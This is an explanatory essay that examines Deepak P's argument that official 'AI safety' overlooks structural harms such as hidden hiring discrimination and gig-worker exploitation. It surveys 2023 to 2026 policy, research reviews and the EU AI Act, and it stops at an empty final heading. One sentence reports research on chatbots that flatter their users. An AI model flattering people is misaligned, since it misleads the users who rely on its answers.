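# Deepak P's argument that AI safety can give structurally harmful AI a veneer of safety

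## Deepak P and the argument he made

Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues that making AI "safe", as governments and companies used the word in 2023, would leave some of its serious social harms in place and might make them easier to accept. He made the argument in a three-page journal article, "AI safety: necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic". He is concerned about systems that work properly and injure nobody in an obvious way, yet exploit workers or disadvantage some groups. He argues that an assurance that such a system is safe would give it a "veneer of safety".

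AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, though people disagree about how much harm the term covers. Many researchers who use it ask how people could keep control of powerful future systems and how to prevent misalignment, a gap between what an AI system does and the values or intentions it should follow. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and power in AI, mostly in systems already in use. An AI ethics researcher might study whether a hiring program discriminates against older applicants, while a safety researcher might study whether a chatbot can help a user make a pathogen or whether it deceives its testers. The two fields overlap substantially and differ mostly in emphasis, but they have separate conferences and often separate funders, and researchers in each have accused the other field of focusing on the wrong problems.

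### From fair clustering to political economy

Deepak P, who also publishes as Deepak Padmanabhan, came to AI ethics from computer science, the subject of all three of his degrees, including a doctorate from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In his author profile at The Conversation, *Deepak Padmanabhan*, he says that he now specialises in AI ethics "with a particular interest in the political economy of AI", which is roughly who owns the technology, who does the work and who takes the gains. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Deepak P 0001*, begins in 2004 with papers on web communities and web search. His papers on fairness become more frequent around 2020, and most of them concern clustering.

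Clustering algorithms sort records into groups of similar ones without using labelled examples. An employer with thousands of applications can cluster them and then shortlist or reject a whole group at once. This saves time, but the groups may divide the applicants by sex, race or age. Alsop (2020), in *Researcher develops algorithm to make artificial intelligence fairer*, reported on FairKM, a method that Deepak P developed with Savitha Abraham and Sowmya Sundaram in Madras. FairKM could correct for any number of attributes, whereas earlier methods corrected for only one, such as gender. Deepak P presented it as a step towards algorithms that would themselves handle fairness in shortlisting.

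In a position paper of the same year, *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) reviewed more than fifteen papers and called the state of the art "quite parochial in outlook". Nearly every method tried to give each cluster the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. If women made up 40% of the applicants, for example, they should make up about 40% of each cluster. Political philosophers have many other ideas of fairness. John Rawls held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and other philosophers would distribute goods by need or by desert. Deepak P found little trace of these ideas in the algorithms.

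The methods also met their one target only approximately, and nobody had asked who was harmed by the shortfall. FairKM builds on K-means, a popular technique that assigns each record to the nearest cluster centre. A fairness correction will therefore tend to move the people at the edges of clusters, whose records are unusual. An applicant might gain or lose a place just because they had a career break of middling length. Finally, Deepak P thought it needlessly restrictive to balance each of several hundred clusters when the employer ultimately just shortlists or rejects each applicant and the balance of the shortlist is what matters.

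This earlier complaint is close to the one he made about AI safety four years later. In both, he objects that specialists choose a target they can measure, work hard to meet it, and lose sight of other kinds of injustice. The titles of his other recent work suggest similar concerns. In 2024 he published "ChatGPT is not OK! That's not (just) because it lies" in *AI & Society*, which also published the safety article, and wrote with James Steinhoff and Stanley Simoes on the political economy of web search. In 2025 he co-authored two papers on geopolitical bias in software that detects fake news.

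### The last weeks of 2023

The safety article responds to about six weeks of official activity. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure. Under it, Biden asked for tests to help ensure that systems "function as intended" and withstand misuse or dangerous modification, and he singled out biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. He addressed workers under the third principle, warning against AI that worsens job quality or brings undue surveillance, and civil rights under the fourth. So the administration did address the kind of harm that troubles Deepak P, but mostly under headings other than safety.

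Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government conceded that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition". It proposed a broad one, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including economic harms. But it limited the agenda to the risks of misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's policy.

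The countries' joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), follows a similar pattern. The signatories affirmed that fairness, accountability and bias mitigation needed attention. But they placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

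Both governments founded institutes that week. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the job of developing standards and providing test environments. The UK government's plan for the British one, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), fits Deepak P's account less well. Its four areas for testing were dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, loss of control and societal impacts. The last of these included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". In a foreword, the responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, warned that AI might "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The government also wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe".

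The last event was on 13 December, when ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group, met in New Delhi. In their *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they promised to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which is close to the wording of Biden's title. They too listed other worries, including unemployment and a lack of transparency and fairness.

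Deepak P contrasts this burst of activity with a decade of scholarship on fairness and accountability in AI, published at venues such as FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). Academics wrote that literature, whereas governments and corporations dominated what he calls the "hype" around safety. The contrast is some reason to ask whose interests the new vocabulary serves, but it does not show that the vocabulary is wrong, since a government or a company may be right about a danger.

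Many of the policies and institutions he was reacting to have since been revoked or renamed. According to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a new executive order revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025. In February the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Fortune (2025) quoted its statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented as "pro-innovation". The British change supports his view that official AI safety tends to leave discrimination aside, and it is clearer evidence than any he had in 2023. But his fear was about the prestige of the word "safety", which both governments have dropped from their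 institutes' names.

### The essay, the article and the preprint

He first made the argument in *AI safety*, an essay for general readers in Policy Circle. The essay is undated, but it mentions Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November and treats the summit and the two institutes as recent news, so it dates from the end of 2023. He starts with the ordinary meaning of "safe". A safe street is one where people can walk without fear, and a safe toy has no parts that a child could choke on. By analogy, safe AI would do no "manifest harm" and carry no risk of it.

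Deepak P posted an expanded, scholarly version of the essay as a preprint on 26 March 2024. The article is in *AI & Society*, volume 40, issue 2, pages 1143 to 1145. dblp lists that issue under 2025, which is why citations of the article differ by a year. Neither the essay nor the article reports data. Deepak P works from official documents, examples and books by other critics of the technology industry.

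### The argument in five steps

Deepak P writes in continuous prose and does not number his claims. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. AI safety, as governments and companies use the term, covers faults, attacks and visible harm. Visible harm is harm that shows itself as a fault, an attack or an evident injury, and corresponds to the "manifest harm" of the essay.
2. AI can do structural harm without any of these. He gives examples of structural harm and no definition, but they have in common that a system works as intended within unequal social or economic arrangements, as when a ride-hailing app serves its passengers well and its drivers badly, or software sifts job applicants.
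3. People can catch such harm only if they can inspect the system, and AI safety does not require that anyone be able to.
4. Structurally harmful AI can therefore count as safe.
5. The label "safe" then normalizes such AI, which suits large technology companies.

The second step shows why a phrase like "function as intended" would not reassure him. If a company designs an app to take a large share of each driver's fare, the app functions as intended when it does so, and a test for malfunction will find nothing.

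The fourth step needs the third as well as the first two. If safety covers only visible harm, and some harm is not visible, then a harmful system can pass. But if a safety regime opened systems to outside inspection, journalists, unions or regulators could find structural harm even if the official testers never looked for it. Deepak P thinks that AI safety, unlike the older work on accountability, does not demand this openness, which is why he calls it insufficient as a guide to the good of society.

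The first four steps concern what a word means and what certain rules require, which a reader can check against documents. In the fifth, Deepak P predicts that buyers, officials or the public will hear "safe" and stop asking about exploitation. In Policy Circle he makes this prediction conditional, writing that if the enthusiasm for safety leads to standards that deal only with manifest harm, those standards "could inadvertently endorse" exploitative or unfair systems. He expects large companies to profit by advertising with a "Safe AI" label and by meeting standards that smaller firms would struggle to afford. The second benefit depends on compliance costs and would exist even if the label misled nobody.

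Deepak P also claims in the article that talk of safety has already influenced the European Union's AI Act, and perhaps not for the better. His main five-step argument does not depend on this claim. If it is true, the change of vocabulary began to affect law before any safety label existed.

### What he leaves out

Deepak P calls AI safety "necessary" in the title, although he gives that word little support in the article, and he does not ask governments to stop testing for dangerous faults. In the essay he spends one sentence on the point, calling the AI safety movement "crucial" and saying that it provides a "necessary foundation for discussion". He had little need to say more, since he takes it as obvious that nobody wants unsafe AI. But he does not say in either text how much effort should go to safety and how much to fairness.

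The article also does not cover human extinction or people losing control of AI, although loss of control was one of the two subjects of the Bletchley summit and is the chief concern of many safety researchers. In the essay, Deepak P touches on these risks once, when he mentions reports that OpenAI staff had warned their board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. He cites the reports as a reason to expect more urgency about safety and does not ask whether the warning was sound. His target is therefore the official and commercial use of the word "safety". A safety researcher could accept all five steps of his argument and still hold that loss of control is the greater danger.

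## Structural harm and the scope of AI safety

Deepak P first makes a claim about how governments and companies use the word "safety", then one about what AI can do to people. The second claim is fairly easy to defend, but the first is harder to judge because official documents often mention discrimination without including a plan to address it.

### Three readings of "safe"

Deepak P takes "safe" to mean that nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens. He derives three readings of "safe AI" from this, each more demanding than the last.

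In the narrowest sense of AI safety, software is safe if it works as expected. Deepak P thinks it naive to call this AI safety, since programmers have always tested for bugs, and he is unsure whether any government meant the term this way. His only evidence that one did is a remark in the UK government's plan for its institute that there was "no common standard in quality or consistency". But the remark is about the safety research that developers do on their own systems, not bugs. Biden's executive order, which includes tests that systems "function as intended", would have been better evidence.

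A stronger reading of safety requires software to keep working as expected under attack. Developers often check this by red teaming, in which their own staff play the attacker and look for weaknesses to fix before release. The evidence for this reading is better, since two working groups at the American institute were titled "red-teaming" and "safety & security".

On the third reading, safe software must also do nothing visibly undesirable, which it could do even without bugs or attacks. Deepak P worries about the word "visibly" because AI now helps decide who gets welfare, credit, medical care and jobs, and the harm from a bad decision may not be visible.

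Safety engineers would agree that the first reading is too weak. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into disasters such as the Challenger explosion and concludes that many accidents happen although every part of a system works as intended. One of its examples is a program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States, using the past cost of each patient's care to measure how ill they were. Because of wider inequalities, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice the problem. Nothing had broken and nobody had attacked the program, so this is a documented case of what Deepak P asserts in his second step. It is better evidence than his own two main examples,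 which are both invented.

### The rejected applicant

In the article, Deepak P imagines an AI system rejecting a woman's job application for reasons that track gender or race, though not in any obvious way. He leaves the details open, but suppose the software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and the women in the pool have more gaps than the men. The applicant learns only that she did not get the job. To see the pattern, she would need the employer's results for hundreds of other applications, which she does not have.

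Deepak P argues that neither of the first two readings covers her case. The software has no bug, since nobody required it to check every reason for a correlation with gender or race, and no hacker was involved. He calls her injury a "harm of misalignment", meaning that the AI does not reflect the public consensus on ethics. He wants such systems to explain their decisions because she would normally have to prove discrimination herself, and she has no evidence.

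### Amir, Alex and Ravi

The other example, from Policy Circle, is a fictional ride-hailing app called Suber. When Amir books a ride, the app's AI picks Ravi, a driver with good reliability ratings, and Amir gets what he wanted. Another driver, Alex, loses work because circumstances beyond his control have lowered his ratings. Ravi does most of the work, but the company takes a significant part of his earnings. Both drivers work under surveillance and constant pressure to perform.

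Ravi's position is quite different from the job applicant's. He can presumably see how much the company takes, and he needs no statistics to know that it is a lot. Alex is somewhere in between, since he knows his rating but may not know how much work he loses because of it.

Ravi's loss is structural, but it is patently visible, at least to him. Some invisible harms, meanwhile, are not structural. A hidden flaw that exposes the passwords of a bank's customers is an ordinary security problem, and red teams look for such flaws. Deepak P tends to merge the two properties. He writes of "structural and invisible harm" as though it were one thing, and says that structural harm can count as safe "as long as it is not patently visible".

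On a more charitable reading, "visible" means visible to the people who set the standards. In the essay, Deepak P says the booking seems safe because it does the customer no direct harm. A tester who thinks about customers would overlook Ravi because he is not a customer and a commission is a normal business term. But on this reading, the problem is a disagreement about fairness. The company could reply that it finds Ravi his passengers and that he accepted its terms, and Deepak P does not say what share would be fair. Opening the software to inspection would help the applicant, who lacks evidence, much more than Ravi, who lacks bargaining power.

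Deepak P's argument also has a smaller inconsistency, about intention. At the end of the article he describes racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and gig-work pay set to maximise a platform's profits as "intentionally harmful", but nobody in the hiring example intended harm. The second step of the argument doesn't require bad intentions and is stronger if it doesn't assume them.

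### Discrimination as misalignment

Deepak P calls the hiring case misalignment, citing a 2023 survey of alignment research by Ji and colleagues. This creates a difficulty for him because alignment is a central part of AI safety. If the software discriminates because it does not incorporate public values, then making it do so is a job for alignment researchers, and his main example of what safety misses would fall within safety.

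Deepak P could reply that he is writing about governments, and that the main concern the governments at Bletchley took from alignment research was losing control of AI. That fairly describes the summit's agenda, but he does not make this argument.

He could also point out that people mean different things by alignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, in which somebody has specified the wrong objective, whereas ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests the objective serves. They also analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields overlap more than that figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in their network had published work containing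 keywords from both.

Whether Suber counts as aligned depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its owner wants, the app is already well aligned, and aligning it better might cost the drivers more. If an aligned system follows the public consensus, as Deepak P assumes, the hiring software is misaligned, because most people condemn discrimination by sex or race and the law forbids it. But there is no similar consensus about a driver's commission, so the app might still count as aligned. Suber is therefore the better example for his first step, although he left it out of the article and used the hiring case instead.

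### How much should "safety" cover?

Whether AI safety leaves out structural harm also depends on how one defines the field, and people who have thought about this disagree.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts a research project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias, privacy and economic harm would all count. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering, partly because the same technical problem can cause both small and very large harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because such material was in its training data.

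On this view Deepak P's first step describes a mistake about what AI safety is. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that many safety researchers make the mistake in practice, even if they would accept the broad definition when asked. They also say that some concerns remain outside even the broad field:

- questions about power and legitimacy, such as who should be allowed to make a decision at all;
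- transparency that people value for its own sake, whether or not it reduces harm;
- justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

They add that safety work generally assumes that some outcome is harmful and can be measured. Preventing the next biased rejection would therefore be safety work, but compensating the woman already rejected mostly would not. In Ravi's case, somebody would first have to decide whether the commission is a harm, and who should set the commission is a question about power. So AI safety could be as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want and still be insufficient, as Deepak P says in his title.

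Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, also asks for a broader mandate, but she mainly objects to equating safety with preventing human extinction. She wants AI safety to learn from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, with incident reports, independent audits and basic safeguards for any system used in "safety-critical or rights-critical settings". Hiring software would presumably qualify. However, she says one advantage of her approach is that legislators could target "specific, observable failure modes". An app that takes a large commission has not failed, so nobody would file an incident report about it. Her reform would therefore weaken the first step in the applicant's case but leave it mostly intact in Ravi's.

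Others want to keep the term "AI safety" narrow. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted one name for preventing that and another for making sure banks' AI lends fairly, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Albergotti agreed, comparing AI safety with the American agency for workplace safety, which does not also have to prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. Someone with this view can fully accept Deepak P's first step and see nothing wrong. Discrimination would need its own experts and rules under its own name, and the remaining danger would be that the public takes "safe" to mean "fair".

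In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed this history, saying that AI safety had been broad from the beginning and that the British institute had tried to narrow it. She cited a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris mentioned the surveillance of workers by algorithms, one of the complaints about Suber. Deepak P also cites Harris, but for examples of faulty AI in medicine and the courts, which he treats as manifest harm. If Nelson is right, his first step fits the British government better than the American one.

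Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, approach the question from safety science, which studies how to keep things like aircraft and power stations from hurting people. Safety in that field usually means freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the concept has spread to milder harms, such as low mood, and to new kinds of harm, which include human extinction as well as systemic injustice. They think this expansion makes risk assessments more complete but also leads to disputes over what the field is for. They warn that the word "safety" could become useless if everything is a safety issue, but they decline to say whether the expansion has been good or bad overall.

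Their account directly challenges the first step, because they say governments have already included injustice in the scope of safety. One of their sources is the British institute's founding plan, which Deepak P also cites.

### Bias at the British institute

Deepak P knew that the plan mentioned social harms, but he argued that the safety initiatives had lofty goals and made hardly any visible effort to meet them. That is too harsh on the plan itself. The UK government proposed to study discrimination partly after systems were released, using incident reports and usage data, and it suggested developing techniques to find bias in training data.

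The institute later did some of this work. It published two case studies of its testing, on misuse and bias, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary, *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. In 2024 ministers offered research grants that would broaden its remit to "systemic AI safety", according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The term is fairly close to structural harm, since the institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains it as research on the wider risks to society from the use of AI, beyond what any single model can do.

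When the government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 and dropped bias from its focus, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. But Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, had promised work on "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as on extreme risks, according to the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, told the newspaper that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

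Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave an answer of sorts in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This is roughly the division of labour that Yudkowsky recommends. Whether it leaves a rejected applicant worse off depends on what those programmes can do for her, and Kyle did not describe their size or powers.

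The renaming is imperfect evidence for the first step. The institute worked on bias in its first years, but apparently so little that the minister could drop the subject and say that nothing had changed. It has also worked on more than crime and weapons since the renaming. In spring 2026, it published research on chatbots that flatter their users and announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes work on "societal resilience".

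### What safety researchers publish

Two reviews of the research literature give a rough idea of whether academics use the word more broadly than governments do.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations, and kept 383 out of nearly 2,800. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that cause a classifier to fail, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. Very few dealt with extinction, so the field was broader than its public image. But much of the work fits Deepak P's first two readings of AI safety, software that works reliably and software that resists attack. The review is poor evidence about research on discrimination, because a paper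 on fair hiring might contain none of the search words, and the reviewers excluded papers that applied only to one narrow use.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, asked more directly about harm to people. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using only titles and abstracts. The first pass sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. The second removed those in which safety or ethics was a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded whether the abstract mentioned any harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence.

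| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers the conferences accepted, while the share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people stayed at about 11%. Training models to behave well, the part of alignment closest to the hiring example, was the subject of 18.2% of the safety papers, and 17% of those mentioned such harm.

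The 11.3% figure has several limitations. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, around misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and assigned most work on social bias to ethics. As they acknowledge, a low figure for safety is partly a result of how they sorted the papers. They also did not count catastrophic risk as harm to people, so a paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could fall into the other 88.7%. They left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. When they compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's, they found that they had classed only 27.3% of the other pair's safety papers as safety, and many of the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

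Some of their other findings depend less on the definition. They identified 254 papers about race, whatever the field, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures themselves, namely filters for toxic language and training meant to make models better behaved, disadvantaged speakers of African American English, but they presented this as a problem of ethics.

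Silva and Oduro's findings on the safety frameworks of leading AI developers may be the evidence most relevant to Deepak P's first step, which is about governments and companies. In these frameworks, companies say which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. Most name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use, which could include the rejected job applicant's case.

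## Transparency and what safety rules require

The third step of the argument is that people can catch structural harm only if they can inspect the system, and that AI safety does not require systems to be inspectable. The first claim depends on what an inspection would show, and the second on what the laws require. Several of those laws have changed since Deepak P wrote.

### Code, objectives and reasons

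Deepak P names three kinds of transparency and says there may be more. "Technological transparency" means disclosing a system's source code and training data. A company could also disclose the system's objectives, such as efficiency, profit or less waste, or justify every decision the system makes.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, and she suspects that it treats women worse than men. If she had the code and the training data, she could hire an expert to rebuild something close to the bank's model and test it on invented applicants who differ only in sex, or in something that tends to go with it, such as part-time work. The results could be strong evidence of a pattern of bias, though weaker evidence that she herself deserved the loan. But the data would include other customers' financial records, which the bank could hardly publish, so in practice a regulator would probably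 have to inspect the code and data instead.

If the bank disclosed its objectives, she would learn whether it built the software to predict who will repay or who will be profitable. These differ because a customer who keeps paying late fees can be very profitable. Objectives may matter even more in welfare. An agency might build software to reduce overpayments and give no weight to the harm of cutting off people who are entitled to the money. A claimant who could show this would have a good complaint to take to a newspaper or a legislator, but she would not have proved that the software was wrong about her.

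Being given reasons would help her most with her own case. If the bank had to tell her that it refused the loan because of a two-year gap in her employment, she could correct any mistake in her record. Deepak P adds that if the explanation cites factors that correlate with a protected characteristic, the harm "could be caught". But the bank's letter would mention the gap and not her sex. She would still need data on other applicants to show that the rule disadvantages women.

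None of the three kinds gives her those figures directly, but a table of approvals and refusals by sex would, and the bank could publish one without revealing any code. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act already requires many American mortgage lenders to report similar data, including the race, sex and outcome for each application. Outsiders can sometimes find a structural harm by counting results, so the "only if" in the third step is too strong. But somebody still has to release the numbers, and his complaint that safety rules do not secure this kind of openness is unaffected.

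### Why developers might prefer opacity

If a rule requires only that nothing go visibly wrong, a developer can comply by removing a harm or by hiding it. Deepak P expects many to take what he calls the "opaqueness route" because full transparency is harder and may be expensive. A company that volunteers to be transparent also invites public scrutiny and possible embarrassment. This account of the incentives is plausible, but he gives no example of a developer who acted on them. Companies also have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing applicants from learning to game a scoring system. A law that made every company disclose would at least remove the disadvantage of disclosing first.

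Disclosure also does little about a harm that people already know about, such as the commission that Ravi pays in the Policy Circle essay. If the company disclosed that its objective was profit, he would probably not be surprised, and he would earn the same from his next fare. He needs a union, a competing app or a law on minimum pay, although a union might find the company's figures useful in a negotiation. Deepak P's essay, which uses the drivers as its example, does not mention transparency. He asks for it in the article, where his example is hidden discrimination.

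### What Biden's order required

Deepak P notes that Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government but not with the public. He is right that this would not expose the structural harm he is concerned about. The requirement applied to developers of very powerful models, and a report on whether such a model helps people make weapons would not help a woman who cannot get a loan.

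However, he is wrong that the safety initiatives made hardly any visible effort towards their social goals, at least in the case of this order. The text in the Federal Register has sections on workers and civil rights, both with instructions to particular officials. Biden told the labor secretary to issue guidance that employers who monitor workers with AI must still pay them for the hours they work. He gave the health secretary 180 days to publish a plan for automated systems in public benefits. The plan was to promote notifying recipients, checking for unjust denials and letting people appeal to human reviewers. He also told the Attorney General to support agencies in enforcing existing law against AI-related discrimination. HackerNoon's *Biden order strengthens civil rights protections in AI systems* reprints that passage.

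Officials started this work within months. The Justice Department requested comments on AI in criminal justice under the order's civil rights section, and The Leadership Conference (2024), a coalition of American civil rights groups, responded in May 2024. On 28 March that year, two days after Deepak P posted his preprint, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI. It set minimum practices for both "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with additional ones for rights-impacting AI, according to *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. A separate category for rights, with stricter rules than the one for safety, is close to what Deepak P was asking for. However, the memorandum covered only government agencies, not private companies such as banks or other private employers.

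Much of this ended after President Trump revoked the order. In April 2025 his budget office replaced the memorandum with one that merges the two categories into a single class of "high-impact" AI, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Agencies must still test such systems, assess their impact and offer human review and appeals, but Covington found that the new memorandum dropped the extra practices for rights-impacting AI. Brightmine's *Trump's Executive Orders*, a guide for personnel managers, also records the removal of two federal guidance documents on discrimination by hiring software. Deepak P's criticism therefore fits American policy in 2026 better than it fitted the order he criticised.

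### Did talk of safety change the EU AI Act?

Deepak P claims that enthusiasm for safety had already begun to weaken the EU AI Act. He says that "safety" in the April 2021 draft meant the safety of natural persons, but that by December 2023 the word described the AI, and people had "taken a backseat". His evidence is one sentence in a European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, about a deal "to ensure AI in Europe is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy".

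The claim does not stand, because the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal already used the word in the way he thinks was new. Its first specific objective was that AI systems on the EU market "are safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights and Union values". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, used nearly the same words in its announcement of the 2023 deal, reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). In December 2022, eleven months before the Bletchley summit, the Council had also called for "safe AI that respects fundamental rights" in the title of a press release, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* links to.

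Protection for people also survived into the final law, Regulation 2024/1689. Under Article 1, in the European Commission's online edition, the law's purposes include a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights" against the harmful effects of AI. The press release Deepak P quotes goes on to list a ban on emotion recognition at work, compulsory assessments of the impact on fundamental rights, and a right to complain and receive explanations. Such explanations are one of the kinds of transparency he wants. Earlier in the same article, he gives a better account of the Act, describing it as older than the excitement over safety and saying that parts of it have a "distinctly different tone".

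He could have made a more limited claim. In the final negotiations, legislators agreed on duties for the most capable general-purpose models, such as adversarial testing and incident reports, that were not in the 2021 proposal and resemble the agenda at Bletchley. The summit may have had some influence, although ChatGPT had also appeared since the proposal and would have been reason enough to add them. Either way, legislators kept the protections against discrimination alongside the new duties.

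### What the law requires in late 2026

European law now requires some of each kind of transparency, but the part that would help a rejected applicant most is not yet working.

Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, but can give less detail about some other sources to protect trade secrets. A publisher could use the summary to check whether a company had copied its website. The woman at the bank would learn nothing from it about the records behind her credit score. Article 53 also does not require companies to publish source code.

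The annexes to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also require technical documentation to state what the developer designed a system to optimise for. This is almost exactly the disclosure Deepak P describes, except that the developer must give it to the authorities, not the public.

Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements. The system must be "high-risk", a class that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The bank or agency that used the system has to answer, but she would not receive the other applicants' results.

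This right has little practical effect for now. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but it depends on the postponed rules. As Commission officials explained when they proposed the delay, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody yet owes an explanation under the article. Until then the woman has to rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which mainly covers fully automated decisions and which Deepak P credits with a partial attempt at transparency.

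Some high-risk systems may stay exempt for longer. If a system was on the market before the new date, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but systems for private companies have no such deadline. The Act might therefore never require a bank to explain its refusals if it keeps using an old scoring model unchanged.

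Two American state laws are closer to what Deepak P means by AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

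| Rule | What developers or users of AI must disclose | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Safety test results | US government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Public | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for a decision | Person affected | No practical effect before December 2027 |
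| SB 53 | Plans for catastrophic risk | Public | In force |
| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Public | Begins 1 January 2027 |

The two state laws are good evidence for the third step. They require a fair amount of disclosure, but it concerns dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the laws apply to the companies that build the largest models. If a credit model disadvantaged a million women without killing anyone or destroying any property, the laws would not require its developer to report it. This does not make them bad laws, because legislators wrote them to address catastrophes, and a company that published all its approval rates could still be careless about pathogens.

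### Can harmful AI count as safe?

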